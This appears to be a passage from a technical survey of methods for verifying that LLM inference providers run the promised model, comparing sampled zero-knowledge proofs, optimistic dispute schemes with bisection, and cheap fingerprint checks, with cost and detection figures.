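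Lim and Yong tested this attack on parts of a GPT-2 computation. They made two of 25 parts false and let the cheating prover redraw the sample until it included neither false part. Each attempt took 12.5 milliseconds on a laptop. Even with ten parts in the sample, the attack needed three attempts on average. The most it needed in 200 trials was 16, which took about a fifth of a second.

Once an outsider has drawn the sample, a dishonest provider knows which proofs it would fail and may claim that a server crashed instead of submitting them. The penalty for a missing proof therefore has to be about as large as the penalty for a failed one. Any allowance for honest failures also lets a provider cheat. If a contract forgives missing proofs for 1% of the sample, a provider can cheat on 1% of its requests and withhold every proof that would expose it.

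Song has the provider respond to a breakdown by declaring a public outage for a whole period, never by failing an individual request. This rule is mainly meant to stop failures from leaking information about the model, but it also makes it harder to drop one inconvenient proof unnoticed.

The auditor may also have to read the prompts and replies in the sample, as with Sable. Customers who don't want a stranger to see theirs could sample their own requests, as long as they choose the sample after the replies arrive.

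### Proving a few blocks of one computation

Lim and Yong work at TrueOpen, a company that plans to use their protocol in its inference network. The protocol cuts one run of the model into blocks, with a cut after each attention step and each feed-forward step. Llama-2-70B has 80 layers, which gives 163 blocks, including one that turns the prompt into numbers and one that chooses the output token.

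The provider first commits to the values at every boundary between blocks. Someone else then draws a few blocks at random, and the provider proves that each one turns its committed input into its committed output. The provider also always proves the first and last blocks, because they tie the computation to the prompt and the answer. The auditor can later ask for proofs of more blocks, or all of them, under the same commitments.

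In the test with Llama-2-70B, the provider committed to all the boundaries and proved five blocks, three of them random, in 1,259 seconds on a server with 2 terabytes of memory and no GPU. The proof was 4.34 MiB and took 46 seconds to check.

The test shows that the method can handle a 70-billion-parameter model, but it doesn't show that a service could use it. The sequence had room for only eight tokens, and the 1,259 seconds exclude the 13.5 hours the software took to run the integer model. Lim and Yong did not prove all 163 blocks, so the saving at this size is unknown.

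The chance of catching a cheating provider depends on how many blocks are false. With three random draws from 161 blocks, a single false block has a 1.9% chance of being drawn. If the provider skips half of the blocks, the chance of drawing at least one skipped block is about 87%. If it runs a different model throughout, nearly every block is false and the first draw will probably expose the substitution.

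Even a 1.9% chance of detection may be enough to deter a cheat that saves computing time. If the auditor checks every request this way, the deterrence condition requires a penalty of about 54 times the gain. But skipping one average block saves only about 1/161 of the computation, so the penalty has to exceed just a third of the cost of the request.

To change an answer, a provider might alter the output of one block and run all the later blocks honestly from there. This saves no computation, but it may produce the answer the provider wants, and only one block is false. An auditor would need 160 independent checks of the same false computation for a 95% chance of catching it, but a customer's request normally gets only one.

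A test on TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, can be used to compare the two kinds of sampling at the same cost. Proving all 47 of the model's blocks took 1,256 seconds. Proving seven of them, five chosen at random, took 277 seconds, or 22% as long. For the same money, a provider could instead prove 22% of its requests in full. The table shows the chance of catching one dishonest request, calculated from these figures.

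| What the provider did in one request | 22% of requests proved in full | Seven of 47 blocks proved in every request |
|---|---|---|
| Made one block false | 22% | 11% |
| Made 22 blocks false | 22% | 97% |
| Made every block false | 22% | 100% |

Sampling blocks is far better against a provider that runs another model or skips many layers, and worse against one that makes a single well-placed change. The 22% is uncertain because blocks differ in size and the timing comes from one draw. Proving ten random blocks instead of five took 26% as long as proving the whole model and had a 22% chance of catching a single false block.

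### Packing requests into one proof

Lim and Yong found that most of the proving time for TinyLlama was spent on the weights. Doubling the text from eight tokens to 16 raised the time only from 94.8 to 99.0 seconds. They therefore packed several requests into one run of the model and blocked attention between the requests. Twelve packed requests took 181.9 seconds, or 15.2 seconds each, compared with 99 seconds for one request alone.

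The time for twelve separate proofs is an estimate, calculated by multiplying the 99 seconds by twelve. For three requests, separate and packed proving were both timed, and packing cut the total from 295.6 to 116.4 seconds.

Proving requests together would probably save less for ordinary requests. The requests tested had at most 16 tokens each, so nearly all the work was the same for one request as for twelve. With 4,096-token sequences in Sable, proving four together instead of one cuts the time per token by only about a third.

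Packing also weakens the audit, because all twelve requests share one draw. If the draw misses a false block, that block goes unchecked for the whole batch, so the batch does not count as twelve independent checks.

The prototype has other limits. It doesn't hide the weights, and its integer version of TinyLlama picks the same token as the original at only 85% of positions. The test machine also generated its own cryptographic parameters. Whoever generates such parameters may be able to forge proofs, so a real service would need to get them from a more trustworthy process.

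### Choosing layers by importance

An auditor who can check only some layers might prefer those with the most influence on the output. *NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) proposes ranking layers by Fisher information, which measures how strongly a model's predictions respond to small changes in its weights. NanoZK makes a separate proof for each layer and links the proofs with commitments to the values that pass between layers.

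Half the layers, chosen by the ranking, covered 64.7% of GPT-2's total sensitivity, compared with 54.3% when chosen at random. Across three models, the average gain was 9.6 percentage points. These figures measure sensitivity to weight changes, not the chance of catching a provider.

A fixed ranking is also predictable. A provider that knows which layers the auditor prefers can compute those in full and skip the others, which may save just as much computing time. Wang therefore assumes that the auditor keeps the selection secret or accepts a random check, and presents the ranking as a way to save effort rather than a security guarantee. One proposed option draws layers at random but makes the influential ones more likely to be chosen.

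An ordinary random draw of *k* out of *L* layers has a *k*/*L* chance of catching one false layer. The provider has to commit to the values between all the layers before the draw. Wang suggests deriving the draw by hashing those commitments, but Lim and Yong defeated that method in a fraction of a second. An outside source of randomness would be safer.

The provider saves proving time only if it can wait until the layers are drawn before making the proofs. If it has to prove every layer in advance, only the auditor saves effort. Wang also measured NanoZK's proofs of complete layers only at sizes far below a commercial model's, with rows of up to 128 numbers per token, compared with 5,120 in Qwen2.5-32B.

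### Sampling the floating-point run

FlashProve-Next uses the server's usual floating-point model, which avoids the extra serving cost of the integer model. As the model runs, added software records the inputs and outputs of each matrix product and attention step. After the reply is complete, the prover commits to these values and proves a random sample of the steps.

For each sampled step, the proof recomputes the result from the recorded inputs and checks that the recorded output differs from it by no more than the hardware's rounding could have caused. Each check starts from recorded values, so small errors don't build up from layer to layer. In tests with five models, Song found no false alarms in 1.85 million blocks of honest computation.

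The server still needs more precise settings than PyTorch's defaults. With the defaults, 2,268 of 3,024 tested rows in an honest run fell outside the permitted error. The more precise settings fixed this and lowered throughput by 1% to 3%.

The prover samples separately from the computation on the prompt, the computation on the reply, and the choice of each reply token. If it sampled from a single pool, a provider could hide cheating in a short reply. For example, a 500-token reply to a 10,000-token prompt accounts for only about 5% of the computation, so few samples would come from it.

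By default, the proof shows only that less than half of each pool is wrong. In every response, a provider could skip just under half of the computation, or replace just under half of the reply's tokens, and still pass. If half of a pool is wrong, each draw has an even chance of missing the errors, and 105 draws all miss them with probability 2^−105. A provider that tried 2^64 different samples would still have less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of passing. The provider can therefore safely derive the sample by hashing, which is not safe with the smaller samples above.

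A stricter limit requires more draws. To show that less than 10% of each pool is wrong, the prover needs 691 draws per pool instead of 105, so the proof costs about 6.6 times as much.

Song chose the default limit because the most common shortcuts affect most of the computation. If the provider uses another model for a whole reply, almost every step is wrong. In a test with Qwen3-0.6B, storing the weights in four bits put 68% of the computation outside the permitted error. A provider that mixes two models to stay below the limit has to keep both in memory and can cut its costs by at most about half.

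Some shortcuts are harder to count because the skipped work still passes the check. For example, a provider can skip a layer and record zeros as its inputs, since zero times any weight is zero. Skipping every other layer this way saved Song 38% of the computation, but only 0.01% of the computation appeared wrong. The revised method also marks a step as wrong if the steps that feed into it are wrong. For the same test, the paper gives the corrected share as 38% in one place and 98.7% in another, and 38% would still pass the default limit. A customer would notice this shortcut anyway because it ruins the output.

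On long texts, a provider could also skip some computation undetected, because many earlier tokens get too little attention to distinguish from rounding error. Song estimates that a provider that knew exactly which tokens to ignore could skip 52% to 55% of the computation at about 32,000 tokens. Recording one more number for each token and attention head lowers that share to between 33% and 37%.

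### What an audit with FlashProve-Next costs

Qwen3-0.6B generated a reply in 5.54 seconds, and FlashProve-Next took about 570 seconds in total to prove it, about 103 times as long. The proof used only 51 draws per pool because an outsider supplied the randomness and Song accepted a higher chance of error, about one in a million. Song proposes auditing at most 1% of responses so that proving costs no more than serving.

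Even that may be too many, because the comparison is with a server that handles one request at a time. In another of Song's tests, on a different GPU, the same model generated 356 tokens a second for one request and 8,468 for a batch of 32. If batching cut the cost of serving by the same factor here, proving would cost about 2,450 times as much as serving. Auditing 1% of responses would then cost 24 times as much as serving all of them. To keep the added cost to 5%, the provider could audit only about one response in 49,000.

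The ratio may be lower for larger models, since the number of draws stays the same while serving takes more computation. The largest model for which Song proved a reply has 4 billion parameters, and that test used six draws in total, too few for a real audit.

The provider also has to record values for responses it never proves. In tests with Qwen3-4B, recording reduced throughput by 1% for a single short request and by 13% for a batch of eight long ones. At low audit rates, recording could add more overhead than the proofs. Song's method is still the only one here designed to hide the weights, the system prompt and the model's private reasoning while the provider keeps serving the original floating-point model.

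### Following a random path

Anchuri and colleagues make the proof so light that a provider could attach one to every answer. A neural network consists of neurons, each of which computes one number from the outputs of neurons in the layer before. The provider commits to all these numbers, and the verifier follows one random path through them:

1. It picks a random neuron in the last layer and asks the provider to open its value, the values that feed into it and the weights on those connections.
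2. It recomputes the neuron's value. If the inputs are 2 and 3 and the published weights are 1 and 2, the sum is 8. A provider that used a model with both weights equal to 1 would have recorded 5 and would fail.
3. It picks one of the neurons that fed into the first and repeats the check, until it reaches the input.

Checking isolated random neurons did not work well in tests. Differences between models tended to appear only in late layers, so a check in an early layer would usually pass even when the output was wrong. A path always includes the late layers and connects the output to the real prompt.

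The provider hashes its intermediate values and opens a few of them, which takes milliseconds, while a full proof takes minutes. The guarantee assumes that two models with very different outputs also have very different intermediate values, a property called trace separation. In tests on image classifiers and Llama-2-7B, a substituted model with clearly different behavior never passed.

The formal guarantee covers only a provider that runs another model and reports that model's values honestly. Anchuri and colleagues also tried several ways of forging the values, and every attempt failed the check. But they acknowledge that subtler tampering with a language model's output may have a high chance of passing, and they leave protection against arbitrary cheating as an open problem.

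The assumption also doesn't cover a substitute whose outputs are close to the original's. A lower-precision copy of the same model may be such a substitute, and serving one is among the easiest ways for a provider to save money.

Each check reveals some of the model's weights and internal values, so the current scheme best suits open models. The provider of a closed model would need to add a zero-knowledge proof of the opened values. Anchuri and colleagues expect this to take much less work than proving the whole computation.

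## Is it enough to prove only disputed answers?

Most proofs in a random audit are for answers that nobody doubts. A provider could avoid this by proving an answer only when someone objects to it. Blockchain developers call this optimistic verification, because everyone accepts a result unless somebody challenges it in time. If people dispute one answer in 100,000, the proofs cost almost nothing. Most of the expense is in finding false answers, which someone has to do before anyone can dispute them.

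### From commitment to ruling

Yao, Su and colleagues (2025), in *TAO*, built a complete scheme of this kind for open models:

1. The model's owner publishes commitments to the weights and to the list of operations the model performs.
2. For each request, the provider sends the reply and registers a commitment to the prompt, the reply, and the GPU and software it used.
3. A challenge window opens, during which anyone who has the prompt and the reply can rerun the model and compare.
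4. If nobody objects before the window closes, the reply becomes final and the provider gets paid.
5. If someone objects, the provider has to defend the reply, and whichever side loses forfeits a deposit.

A coordinator holds the deposits and enforces the deadlines. Yao and colleagues used a blockchain for this, but a trusted company could do the same job.

The scheme needs a way to settle disputes because anyone can raise a false alarm against an honest provider. *Game of Coding* (2026) explains that recording a complaint on a blockchain does not show whether it is genuine. A full proof of the reply would settle the dispute, as would a replay by a referee whom both sides accept.

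### Watching costs more than proving

The dispute rate, *d*, is the share of requests that someone challenges and the provider must then prove. If serving a request costs 1, the scheme adds

*c* + *w* × *v* + *d* × *r*

where *c* is the cost of the commitment, *w* is the share of requests that watchers check, *v* is the cost of one check and *r* is the overhead ratio.

In the batched Qwen example, with one dispute in 100,000 requests and a ratio of 50, proving adds 0.00001 × 50 = 0.0005, or 0.05%. A watcher can read the prompt and finished reply in one pass rather than generate the reply again. This pass takes 37% of the serving time in this example. For the commitment, the table below uses 0.3%, the slowdown Yao and colleagues measured on Qwen3-8B for the software settings their scheme requires.

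| Share of requests watched | Commitment | Watching | Proving disputes | Total added cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.3% | 37% | 0.05% | 37% |
| One in 100 | 0.3% | 0.37% | 0.05% | 0.7% |
| One in 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.04% | 0.05% | 0.4% |

For a service with 1,000 GPUs, watching every request would take about 370 more GPUs, while proving only the disputed ones would take half a GPU. Proving would take as many GPUs as watching only if people challenged about one request in 140.

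*EigenAI* (Alves, Stephens and colleagues, 2026) puts the running cost of its optimistic system close to that of ordinary inference, because the system re-executes a reply only when someone disputes it. This accounts for the cost of settling disputes but omits the cost of deciding which replies to dispute.

Watchers can check a sample instead, but false answers outside the sample then go unnoticed, as they do in a random audit. A check costs much less than a proof, so on a budget of 5% of the serving cost, watchers can check about one request in eight, while random proofs cover one in 1,000.

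The formula leaves out the extra cost of serving Sable's integer model. A provider pays this on every request, whether it proves only disputed answers or uses random audits.

### Narrowing a dispute to one operation

A referee can settle a dispute without rerunning the whole model. If two parties start from the same input but get different outputs, there must be a first operation where their results differ. They can find it by bisection, which means repeatedly halving the part of the computation they have to search.

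Suppose the computation starts with 3, doubles it, adds 1, squares the result and subtracts 9. The challenger gets 6, 7, 49 and 40, while the provider claims 6, 8, 64 and 55. They first compare their values after the second step, 7 and 8. These differ, so the error is in the first two steps. Both have 6 after the first step, so they disagree about whether 6 + 1 is 7 or 8, which the referee can work out alone.

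The number of rounds grows slowly with model size. The models Yao and colleagues tested have between 1,000 and 5,000 operations, and a dispute over Qwen3-8B took 13 rounds. Splitting the computation into twelve parts each round instead of two cut the rounds for a smaller model from 11 to about three. *Optimistic TEE-Rollups* (2025) proposes finding the disputed layer first, then the disputed matrix product within it.

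The challenger has to recompute the disputed part in every round, but that part keeps shrinking. For Qwen3-8B, the challenger did the equivalent of between 0.46 and 1.00 forward passes over the whole dispute. Settling a dispute this way therefore takes far less computation than a full proof, although the test covered the prediction of a single token and not a whole reply.

Bisection is also much better than random sampling at finding a small change. Lim and Yong's three random draws had only a 1.9% chance of including a single false block, but a challenger who reruns the model can trace the disagreement to that block, as long as the change is larger than ordinary rounding differences.

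*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) uses the method when a client gives the same job to two or more providers. If their outputs differ, the dispute goes through two phases. The first finds the step where the providers diverged, such as one step of training or inference. In the second, each provider sends a list of fingerprints, one for every operation in that step, and the referee looks for the first mismatch.

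The referee can often then decide without any arithmetic, because one provider may have used the wrong operation or an input that does not match the committed weights. The referee needs to run the operation only when the providers agree on the operation and its inputs but report different outputs. Running it takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model.

Verde guarantees the right answer if at least one provider is honest. If all of them are dishonest, the referee eliminates all but one and accepts the remaining provider's wrong answer. The client also pays for at least two full runs of every job, even when the providers agree.

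The same search could shrink a cryptographic proof. A provider that had committed to the values passed between operations would have to prove only the disputed operation, and could do so in zero knowledge. This would take a small fraction of the work of a full proof, plus a fixed amount of work to open the commitment to the weights.

### When honest replays disagree

Bisection assumes that two honest parties get the same numbers, but floating-point results depend on the order of addition. Suppose a machine keeps two significant digits and adds 10, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds from left to right, it rounds 10.4 to 10 both times and ends with 10. If it adds the small numbers first, it gets 10 + 0.8, which rounds to 11. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which a large Qwen model ran one prompt 1,000 times, always choosing the most likely next token, and produced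 80 different replies.

Arun and colleagues solve this with RepOps, a library that fixes the order of additions on every GPU. On A100s, inference took 58% longer for a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and 98% longer for an 8-billion-parameter one. On an older T4 GPU, the smaller model took 218% longer. At 98%, each run takes about twice as long, so running a job on two providers costs about four times as much as running it once normally. These tests used 32-bit numbers on a single GPU. Commercial servers use 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, so the slowdown there would be larger.

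Alves and colleagues lost much less speed by requiring everyone to use the same type of GPU. Their matrix routines ran at 95% to 98% of the speed of NVIDIA's standard library, and 10,000 test runs on H100s matched bit for bit. No outputs matched between an A100 and an H100, so a referee in this system must own the same type of GPU as the provider.

*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) removes that restriction. Cankaya, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, found that unmodified serving software gives identical results on repeated runs as long as the GPU type, software versions, number format, batch size and division of the model among GPUs stay the same. Of these, only the batch size normally changes while the server is running, so the provider has to record only one extra number for each pass. The exceptions were a few routines for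 integer-compressed weights, in which parts of the GPU add to the same total in an order that can vary between runs.

Cankaya then wrote a program that runs on an ordinary processor and imitates the rounding of four NVIDIA GPUs, including the A100 and the H100. It reproduced a full pass through Qwen3-4B bit for bit, though most tests covered single blocks. An emulator like this suits bisection because the referee has to imitate only one operation, and so needs neither the provider's GPU nor much speed.

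With exact matching, a cheating provider also can't pass off a discrepancy as rounding error, and an honest provider doesn't risk losing its deposit because of rounding. In Cankaya's tests, the text of the other requests in a batch never affected the result. A referee could therefore replay one customer's request without seeing anyone else's.

Exact replay is less suitable for routine checks. Prefill and decoding round differently, so a watcher checking for identical bits would have to generate the tokens one by one at the original batch size instead of processing the finished reply in one fast pass. On a GPU, replaying one request from a batch of 32 could take nearly as long as serving the whole batch.

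TAO instead accepts small differences. Yao and colleagues measured how far each operation's results vary among four types of GPU, then set the limit at three times that variation. None of the 1,000 honest runs per model would have given grounds for a dispute. Yao and colleagues also tried to change a model's output while keeping every operation within its limit, and all 1,250 attempts per model failed.

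A looser limit derived from the rules of floating-point arithmetic let through up to 2.4% of attacks on Qwen3-8B. TAO therefore has a committee check any result within the looser limit against the tighter one. This works only if most of the committee is honest.

### Who is able to object?

In principle, anyone can rerun a model with open weights. Yao and colleagues assume that challengers have about as much computing power as the provider. A customer can rerun Qwen2.5-32B on one large GPU, but few customers could rerun Llama 4 Maverick. Most would have to pay a watcher to rerun it for them, and show the watcher their prompts.

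A customer of a closed-weights service has nothing to compare the reply with. Song points out that the low-compute checks and the replays all require the weights, the full text the model read and often the random seed, and that the customer has none of these. A provider could give these to an auditor under a confidentiality agreement, but the public would then have to trust the auditor.

A customer could still demand a proof without evidence by paying for it in advance and getting a refund if the proof fails. With FlashProve, which hides the weights, the price would be nearer the 5.1 cents for a single window than the 0.8 cents in a full batch, because rare disputes fill batches slowly. A service with a million requests a day and one dispute in 100,000 would need more than two days to fill a batch of 24. Customers would in effect choose which answers to audit, and only those who suspect something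 would be protected.

Alves and colleagues keep customers' prompts private by publishing encrypted records that verifiers can open only inside trusted hardware. As a result, an outside watcher cannot check a reply before challenging it. In practice, objections would have to come from the customer or from random checks.

*Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* describes a method that gives customers who cannot run the model something to compare its results with. The customer hides three extra tokens among the prompt's tokens, then compares the scores the model gives them with the expected scores in a table made in advance. Honest runs differed from the table by at most 10.9 on the distance measure used, while one small step of further training produced a difference of at least 471.

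The provider must not be able to tell which tokens are extra, so the method works only with encrypted or otherwise private inference, which can be very slow. It also requires public weights and a trusted party to make the table. A provider that skips one token of a 100-token prompt still passes 97% of the time, although this saves very little computation.

### Cheap checks that could start a dispute

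A watcher needs a check that takes little compute and rarely accuses an honest provider. In *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025), the provider records a fingerprint of the final layer's output while generating the reply. Every 32 tokens, it saves the positions and values of the 128 largest numbers, which rounding disturbs least, and packs them into 258 bytes. The watcher later runs the finished text through the model and compares the resulting values with the saved ones.

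In tests with several models and GPUs, TOPLOC made no errors. It detected a different model, a different number format and hidden additions to the prompt, some only four tokens long. Checking took 81 milliseconds for a 13-billion-parameter model, and making the fingerprint took 0.26 milliseconds per token. In the batched Qwen example, a generated token takes 1.85 milliseconds, so the fingerprint would add 14% to that time if the GPU had to wait for it.

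*INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes the use of TOPLOC in training a model on text generated by strangers' computers. Checking the text was up to 100 times faster than generating it, and people whose machines submitted invalid batches lost money.

TOPLOC's main weakness is that its fingerprint shows only that the right model processed the text, not that it generated it. A provider could generate a reply with a small model, run the large model over it once and record a valid fingerprint. Ong and colleagues also found only a small margin between 8-bit and 16-bit versions of a model. Karvonen and colleagues report that TOPLOC's fixed threshold fails to detect minor changes such as lower precision.

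Karvonen and colleagues also check the choice of tokens. Many servers sample by adding random noise to each token's score and picking the token with the highest total. A checker with the seed can recreate the noise. Suppose two tokens have scores of 5.0 and 4.6, and the noise adds 0.1 and 0.7. The totals are 5.1 and 5.3, so the server should pick the second token. If the provider sent the first, the gap is 0.2. Rounding occasionally causes a small gap, while using a different model or setting causes more gaps and larger ones.

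This method, Token-DiFR, adds no overhead for the provider because the reply is the evidence. It distinguished a model with 4-bit weights from the original almost perfectly within 300 tokens, at a false-alarm rate of at most 1%. A related method, Activation-DiFR, compares compressed internal values and needed only two tokens, but the provider has to record those values.

Subtler changes take more text to detect. Detecting that a provider stored attention's keys and values in 8 bits typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens, far more than one ordinary reply contains. Token-DiFR also became less sensitive when the checker and the provider used different GPUs, and in that setting it missed a small change in Qwen3-30B-A3B's sampling temperature. Token-DiFR works well for discovering that a service has quietly changed its model, but poorly for proving that one short reply is false.

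Customers of open models can check replies without the provider's help. If they request greedy decoding, which uses no random seed, they can compare the replies against their own copy of the model.

*TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) is designed so that the checker doesn't need a GPU. The provider commits to the model's internal values and opens the ones the checker asks for. On LLaMA2, the added time was 0.97% of inference time for the provider and 0.12% for the checker.

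The method takes little computation, but its guarantee is weaker. Baser and colleagues acknowledge that an opening proves that a value is the one the provider committed to, but not that the model produced it. The chance of catching a false output depends on which layers the checker picks. The method also needs a published model and a trusted party to generate its cryptographic parameters.

| Check | Added cost for the provider | What the checker must have | Main weakness |
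|---|---|---|---|
| TOPLOC | 0.26 milliseconds and 8 bytes per token | Weights, full prompt, GPU | Does not show that the model wrote the text |
| Token-DiFR | None | Weights, full prompt, settings, seed, GPU | Needs hundreds or thousands of tokens |
| Activation-DiFR | Recording a short fingerprint | Weights, full prompt, settings, GPU | Does not check sampling |
| TensorCommitments | 0.97% of inference time | Published model and parameters, no GPU | Depends on the layers chosen |
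| Hidden extra tokens | Three more tokens, plus private inference | Trusted table of scores, no model | Misses skipped prompt tokens |

Ong and colleagues contrast TOPLOC with zkLLM, which they say would need 23 days to generate proofs for a 2,000-token reply and 18 days to check them. Karvonen and colleagues repeat the figures but assign the 23 days to commitments and the 18 to proving. Both estimates count zkLLM's one-time commitment 2,000 times and assume that every token is proved separately. zkLLM took about 13 minutes to prove a single pass over 2,048 tokens. Lightweight checks still have a huge advantage, but it is smaller than these estimates suggest.

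### False alarms and false challenges

Even a low false-alarm rate can add a lot to the cost. If watchers checked every request, 1% of honest replies set off an alarm and every alarm required a full proof, at least 1% of replies would be disputed. If proving a reply costs 50 times as much as serving it, proving that 1% would add 50% to the cost of serving, as much as a random audit of 1% of requests.

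An alarm should therefore trigger a second check before a proof. If the second check takes as much compute as serving the request, running it on 1% of replies adds only 1% to the compute used for serving. The provider then has to prove only the replies that fail both checks.

Some challengers will be dishonest. Ong and colleagues warn that customers could search for unusual prompts that make an honest provider fail the fingerprint check. Rewarding successful challenges would encourage this, so a failed check should not be enough to take the provider's deposit.

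Deposits discourage challenges made only to waste the provider's time. A Sable proof in the Qwen example costs 7.2 cents, so a ten-cent deposit would cover it. But the provider also has to finish each proof by a deadline. At roughly 100 seconds per proof, 10,000 challenges in one day would keep about 12 GPUs busy and cost the attacker $1,000 in lost deposits. A provider with a single proving GPU would miss most of the deadlines and lose disputes it should have won.

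### Who pays the watchers?

If watchers earn money only by catching false answers, they earn nothing from an honest provider, so they have less reason to keep checking as the scheme makes false answers rarer. In the batched Qwen example, checking a request takes about 0.036 cents of GPU time. If one answer in 100,000 is false, a watcher spends about $36 for each one it finds, and the reward has to be larger than that. If one in ten million is false, the reward has to exceed about $3,600.

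Yao and colleagues respond by adding random audits, which users pay for through a service fee. Paying verifiers regularly creates a different problem, which *VeriLLM* (Wang, Qu and colleagues, 2025) calls lazy verification. Because the provider is nearly always honest, a verifier can approve every answer without checking it and still collect its fee.

In VeriLLM, each verifier must therefore run the finished text through the model and commit to its verdict and the internal values it computed. The system then requires the verifier to reveal its values at randomly chosen positions. A verifier that skipped the work has nothing valid to reveal and loses part of its deposit. The machines also can't easily tell whether they are serving a customer or checking another machine's reply, so they can't reserve their full effort for one kind of job.

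Wang and colleagues put the compute needed for a check at about 1% of that used for the original inference. This is plausible for a server that handles one request at a time. Solberg's timings give about 2.5% for a 4,096-token prompt and a 512-token reply, and the share would be lower for longer replies. The same check takes 37% of the compute used by the batched server, which needs far less compute per token.

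A single honest verifier can raise a dispute but may not be able to win it. In EigenAI, one honest verifier can expose fraud by replaying the computation, but the ruling depends on a vote and assumes that honest verifiers hold at least two thirds of the money at stake. VeriLLM can escalate a dispute to a zero-knowledge proof, so one honest verifier can prevail against a dishonest majority. A computationally heavy proof is most useful here in an optimistic scheme, because it replaces the vote and few disputes need it. Rounding could still make an honest provider lose if the proof covers a different version of the model from the one the provider served.

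### Harm that cannot wait for the window

Alves and colleagues consider verification most valuable when a model's output triggers an irreversible action, such as a trading program moving money. But a challenge window gives the least protection in these cases. The reply remains provisional until the window closes, and a successful challenge can correct the record and punish the provider but cannot recover the money.

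Waiting for the window to close is safe but slow. With a one-hour window, an agent that made 20 calls in a row and waited each time would need 20 hours. Waiting for a Sable proof of 4,096 tokens at each step would take about half an hour in total and cost about $1.30. For an important payment, buying the proof before acting makes more sense than relying on someone to object afterward.

A dispute window suits work that can be held back or thrown away. In the training described in *INTELLECT-2*, a batch of text that fails its check can be discarded before it reaches the model, which wastes little more than the computing time spent on it.
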